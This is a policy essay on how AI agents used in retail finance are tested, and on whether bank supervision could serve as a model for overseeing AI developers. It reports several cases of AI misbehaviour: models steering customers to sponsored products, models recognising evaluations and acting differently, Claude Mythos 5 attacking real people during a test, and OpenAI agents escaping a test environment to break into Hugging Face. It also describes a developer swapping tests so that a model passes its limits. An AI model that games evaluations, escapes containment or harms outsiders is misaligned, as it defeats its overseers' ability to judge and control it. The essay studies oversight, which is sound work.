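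The evidence on conflicts of interest is weaker. An agent earns no commission and, unlike the Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied, has no bad investment habits to pass on. But the flight tests show that one sentence from the firm can create a conflict. Some models resisted it, and Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers. Wu and colleagues did not give human travel agents the same test, so it is unclear whether people would have been more loyal.

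Agents may also be good at teaching. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments in which models designed to correct a financial misconception could do so with lasting effect. Models that only discussed the misconception did no better than people thinking about it alone, and undirected conversations could reinforce it. A firm that adds a general chatbot to its investment app should not expect the same benefit.

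### Why test results may not predict conduct in use

Simulated customers usually provide a tidy profile and ask one question, whereas real customers leave things out, change the subject and argue. Real customers may also be easier to steer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used invented shoppers in its own test, but it describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Most of these studies also measured recommendations or simulated trades, so they do not show how much money real customers would lose.

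Small technical choices can also distort the numbers. In an early version of Maier and colleagues' flight test, the models appeared to recommend the sponsored option only 4.7 per cent of the time, when the researchers had expected about 65 per cent. The model judging the answers had run out of space before giving a verdict, and the software had recorded those cases as "unclear".

Results also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of the new trials, compared with the figure of about 71 per cent implied by the original study. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

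A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

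The model may have considered that it was being tested without acting differently. Anthropic has published some evidence on this from inside the model. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

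In an earlier experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect by editing the reasoning of models that OpenAI had trained not to deceive people, according to the summary in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they added such thoughts, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. If the first increase applied in the same proportion to an investment agent, a bank that measured 10 bad trades in 10,000 during testing should expect about 18 in real use. Nobody has shown that it does, and the right correction could be larger or smaller.

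Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so. A bank that rents its model is unlikely to have this access, but it can make its tests look more like real accounts and compare the agent's conduct in tests with its conduct after launch. A famous scenario such as the merger tip is probably a poor test, since newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

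Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the episode. In them, the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

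An investment agent could make a similar mistake by treating a customer's real account as a practice account. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A bank whose agent trades on a merger tip in a test should therefore investigate before launch, even if the agent wrote that the merger was probably fictional.

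## Whether financial supervision is a template for overseeing goal-directed AI

The AI models that trade for retail customers also write software and look for security flaws, and no financial regulator oversees that work. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an unknown party had attacked it. Within a week OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break in, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

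If a bank's software had done something similar, examiners could have demanded the records, ordered repairs and, in a serious case, stopped the activity. No US agency has all of these powers over an AI developer, and the template argument is that one should. The full proposal would apply seven features of financial supervision to companies that build advanced AI: licensing before operation, continuing examination with access to internal records, examiners on site, independent validation, named responsible managers, incident reporting, and the power to restrict business.

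### What each feature would mean for a developer

A depositor cannot easily tell a sound bank from a fraud, so a bank needs a licence before it takes deposits. A developer might similarly need permission to release a model above some level of capability. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a licence would have to cover testing as well as release. The regulator would also have to know what evidence to ask for. A bank applicant can show its capital and its managers' records, but there is no agreed way to show that a model will stay inside its test environment.

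Bank examinations continue after licensing because a sound bank can later become reckless. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) describes how examiners visit offices, analyse documents and interview managers. Examiners of an AI developer would want test results for unreleased models, logs of what agents did inside the company, and any warnings from staff. They would need a legal right to see these records and enough expertise to understand them. US bank examiners are still building that expertise. Tolomia (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, but mainly to find out what banks are doing.

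Examiners who work at a bank all year can hear about a problem before anyone writes a formal report. A resident examiner at OpenAI might have learned of the escape on the day its staff did. But the government would have to recruit examiners who could earn far more at the company they were watching, and keep them independent of the staff they saw every day.

Independent validation counters developers' tendency to trust their own models. People with no stake in the launch would test a new AI model and could delay its release. This helps only if the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use, which is less certain now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

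Executives at large financial firms can blame one another's departments when something goes wrong, which the UK's Senior Managers Regime is meant to prevent. Under a similar regime for AI developers, one executive might answer for whether test environments were really closed, and a regulator could ask that person what they had done to check. The executive would need the authority to stop a test, and both the executive and the regulator would need some idea of what counts as a reasonable precaution.

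Incident reporting lets a supervisor warn other firms before the same thing happens to them. US banks must report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The 36 hours start when the bank determines that a serious breach has occurred, so the rule doesn't cover breaches the bank has missed. A California law in force since January 2026 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

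Regulators can also stop a bank from doing something dangerous. According to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), they can order it to end a practice, issue a temporary order before the case is over if the practice could cause serious losses, or end the bank's deposit insurance. Under similar powers, an AI developer might have to suspend tests that have internet access or withdraw a model. The developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) thousands of people have already downloaded.

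Banks also get deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the central bank in return for supervision, and these make customers more willing to trust them. AI developers get no equivalent benefit, so Congress would have to compel them to accept examiners or offer them something they want, such as government contracts.

### The case for the template

Harker was president of the Philadelphia Fed from 2015 to 2025, according to American Banker's *Patrick T. Harker*. The September 2026 op-ed calls existing bank examination a good template, but it concerns banks that use AI, not AI developers. The argument extends fairly naturally to developers, because an examiner does not need a rule for each technology to ask who is in charge of it, what could go wrong and how the company would find out.

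US regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. A bank that rents its model cannot fully answer that question.

Financial supervisors also have long experience with people who adapt to supervision. A trader whose bonus depends on profit, for example, may look for a way round a limit. The Illinois Attorney General describes AI agents in similar terms, saying that developers reward models for achieving goals and penalise failure, which leads the models to take reckless measures. A supervisor used to traders would at least expect this, and would not rely on the agent's own account of what it had done.

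Some academics have proposed using parts of financial supervision to oversee AI. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) applies a structure that many banks use. The staff who build and run a system manage its risks, a separate risk and compliance team challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In a case like OpenAI's, engineers would be responsible for sealing the test environment, the risk team for questioning whether they had, and the auditors for checking whether anybody had tried to break out. The structure makes it less likely that a risk is missed because no department is responsible for it, but there is little hard evidence that it reduces losses, even in finance.

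*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the required outcomes and license private regulators, from which AI companies would have to buy oversight. These regulators could pay higher salaries than an agency and change their methods faster. However, developers might choose the most lenient regulator, which would tempt regulators to be lenient to win business. Credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 crisis because the companies whose debt they rated paid them.

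A single self-regulatory body like FINRA would avoid that competition. But most of FINRA's thousands of members have no stake in any particular case, while a body for leading AI developers might have five members judging their closest rivals. Anand and colleagues reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was urging corporate leaders to join a US-focused group on AI risks. A voluntary group like this could share information, but it would find it hard to discipline anyone because it would lack FINRA's legal authority over its members.

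The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to putting examiners on site. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Federal Reserve set a comparable limit in finance in 2018, when it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its controls. It did not lift the cap until 2025. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers could have replaced their models several times.

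On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They warned that "unchecked AI endangers Americans and could soon threaten our financial system", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They cited the attack on Hugging Face and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had also done dangerous and unlawful things online.

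The coalition made five demands:

- Federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks.
- A government-led response to incidents, with public findings.
- Experienced leaders who can make safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit.
- International cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence.
- No override of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections.

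The first of these resembles independent validation, but the attorneys general did not ask for full bank-style supervision. Their demand for public findings is closer to government air crash investigations, since bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Confidentiality encourages a company to be frank with its supervisor, but it also keeps competitors and the public from learning about a fault. A supervisor could keep routine examinations private and publish its findings after a serious incident.

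### Harm that nobody can repay

Financial losses can usually be measured, and firms can often repay them. AXA Rosenberg repaid the full $217 million that its faulty model cost clients. An AI developer could also compensate a company for a break-in, but it could not compensate people killed in an attack on a hospital or a water system.

Liability also deters a company less once the harm exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $1 billion a year. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion would expect to pay $100 million a year. The liability in the SAFE AI Act draft would therefore give it about a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm.

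Supporters of the template can reply that finance also causes irreparable harm. Most people who lost their jobs after the 2008 crisis never received compensation, which is partly why supervisors try to restrict dangerous practices before a bank fails. The risk of irreparable harm is a good reason not to rely on fines and compensation, but it makes early inspection more valuable, provided the supervisor can recognise the danger.

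### Supervision without a loss history

The danger is easier to recognise in banking because small losses happen often. Banks use value at risk to estimate how much a portfolio could lose in a day. If a bank sets the figure so that losses should exceed it on one day in 100, it should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. International standards treat ten or more such days as strong evidence that the bank's model is wrong, because an accurate model would produce that many in only about 0.03 per cent of years.

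AI developers have no such record for the worst harms. A bank would need 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the chance of failure is less than 1 in 1,000. If a developer says that its model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, each trial lasts a year, so the same evidence would require 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the developer may replace the model after one year.

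Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. If agents escape in 4 of 20,000 test runs one year and 12 of 20,000 the next, a supervisor can see that containment is getting worse, even if no escape did much harm. But the supervisor could not tell from these figures how likely an escape is to end in catastrophe, and a developer with better detection might report more escapes than a careless one.

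Bank supervisors look beyond past losses by using stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis it has never experienced. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected. A supervisor could similarly have an AI developer rehearse an escape by its agents, and time how long staff took to notice it, shut down the agents and warn the victim. This would test the company's response even if nobody knew how likely an escape was.

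The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) raises the more basic objection that AI may not fit existing categories. Supervisors can treat it as a model, as software or as a service from an outside company, and may wrongly assume that one of these is "close enough". For example, a software review might confirm that an agent's program runs correctly but miss that the agent has found a way round a restriction. The Centre recommends that supervisors learn what makes AI different and keep adapting. This approach still relies on examiners, though they could not simply copy bank manuals.

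### The London Whale

A company can also change how it measures risk when it dislikes the result. In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if borrowers fail to repay their debts. The press called one of its London traders the "London Whale" because the positions were so large.

In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reported that JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, tripled the face value of a portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million. At the end of that month the bank approved a new model for calculating value at risk, and the office's reported figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million.

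The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. JPMorgan's investigators later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent, dividing the change of 0.2 by the average of 1.1 gives an increase of about 18 per cent, while dividing it by the sum of 2.2 gives about 9 per cent. The error probably halved the volatility the model measured, making the portfolio look safer.

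Between January and April the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Traders also valued their positions too favourably, and JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. In May the bank returned to its old model. Calculated with that model, average value at risk for the first quarter was $129 million instead of the published $67 million. The bank eventually paid more than $1 billion in penalties.

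JPMorgan already had most of the oversight that an AI developer would have under the template. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, the bank had its own model reviewers, and the OCC had about 65 examiners on site. The OCC received reports of some of the breaches but did not pursue them, and it began investigating the trades only after press coverage in April.

A developer could do much the same without falsifying anything. Suppose it allows an agent to leave its permitted systems in at most 2 per cent of test runs, and a new model does so in 5 per cent. Staff then switch to a test they consider more realistic, and the rate falls to 1 per cent. The new test may be better, but the staff who chose it also wanted to launch the model.

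The best response is to require approval from someone outside the business for any new measure that would bring a company back within a limit, and to make the company report the old measure beside it for, say, a year. JPMorgan's managers and examiners would then have seen the old measure's $132 million beside the new measure's $66 million. Access to records also proved valuable in this case, because Senate investigators could reconstruct the events from the emails, phone recordings and daily risk reports the bank had kept. An AI developer may not keep equivalent records unless the law requires it to.

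### The dispute over examiners' powers

Supervision can also weaken when policy changes. Federal law lets bank regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but doesn't define the phrase. Some courts have used a 1966 definition that covers imprudent conduct whose possible consequences include "abnormal risk or loss or damage". In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a narrower definition. It covers only conduct that has materially harmed the bank, or that is likely to materially harm its financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

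The OCC and FDIC rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It limits when examiners can issue a matter requiring attention. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

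The OCC and FDIC agreed with the rule's supporters that supervision should focus on the risks most likely to cause a bank to fail, and cited the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took a similar view in a May speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). The FDIC is also setting up an independent office to hear appeals from banks, which should help banks that examiners have treated unfairly.

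Opponents argued that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that this did not match their experience. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, and four other senators had asked the two agencies in February to drop the proposal, according to the committee's *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC* (2026). In October, Warren called on all three federal bank regulators to scrap the limits because of growing AI risks, according to Bracken (2026), in *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*.

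Staffing is part of the same dispute. A June letter to the Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), linked cuts in bank examiners to the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Another letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a Wall Street Journal report of October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would reduce its supervision staff by 30 per cent. Senators have asked Bowman about unconfirmed reports that examiners may have come under pressure or lost their roles, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*.

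The London Whale case partly supports the opponents, because under the new definition an examiner who objected in January 2012 might have struggled to justify a formal order. At that point the examiner could have seen a breached limit and a convenient new model, but not a large loss. Even the final loss of $6.2 billion was only about 3.4 per cent of JPMorgan's equity, so the bank's lawyers could have argued that its financial condition was never in serious danger.

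Congress could protect an AI supervisor better by writing its powers into law in more detail, funding it with fees from developers, and letting states enforce the same standards, as the attorneys general want. The protection would be incomplete. The agencies narrowed "unsafe or unsound practice" even though it had been in the statute for decades, and a more detailed definition would be harder to update as AI changed. A weak supervisor can also give false reassurance if the public assumes it is watching closely. But bank examiners still have access to records and can act on serious risks, which is more than any US agency can do at an AI developer.

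### Which features transfer

Much of the template is useful for AI developers, but the parts of it that depend on measuring financial losses are not.

| Part of financial supervision | Does it transfer? | What a legislature would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | As it is | List the events that developers must report |
| Named responsible managers | As it is | Choose the activities that need a named person |
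| Access to internal records | As it is | Require developers to keep test results and agents' logs |
| Examiners on site | With changes | Pay enough to hire AI engineers, and rotate them between companies |
| Licensing | With changes | Cover risky tests and internal use as well as release |
| Independent validation | With changes | Rely on near misses and rehearsals, and control changes of test |
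| Power to restrict business | With changes | Allow action before any loss, and before a developer publishes weights |
| Comparing a model's forecasts with past losses | Not for rare disasters | Find other evidence |
| Acting only on material harm to the firm | No | Count harm to other people |
| Compensation as the main remedy | Not for the worst harms | Put prevention first |

The features of financial supervision that transfer to AI unchanged mostly let a supervisor see what a company has done. Congress could adopt them before researchers agree on how dangerous a model is, because they do not depend on that judgment. Licensing and validation are harder because someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and examiners have no established standard for that.

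The test of material financial harm is the part of financial supervision most clearly unsuited to AI. Under this test, a supervisor reviewing the Hugging Face attack would have to judge whether OpenAI had lost enough money to weaken its finances, even though the victim was another company. A supervisor of AI developers would need the power to act on harm to outsiders even if a developer remained profitable.

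Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. A supervisor would therefore have to review the model before publication, and would need stronger evidence that it is safe than for a model the developer could still switch off.
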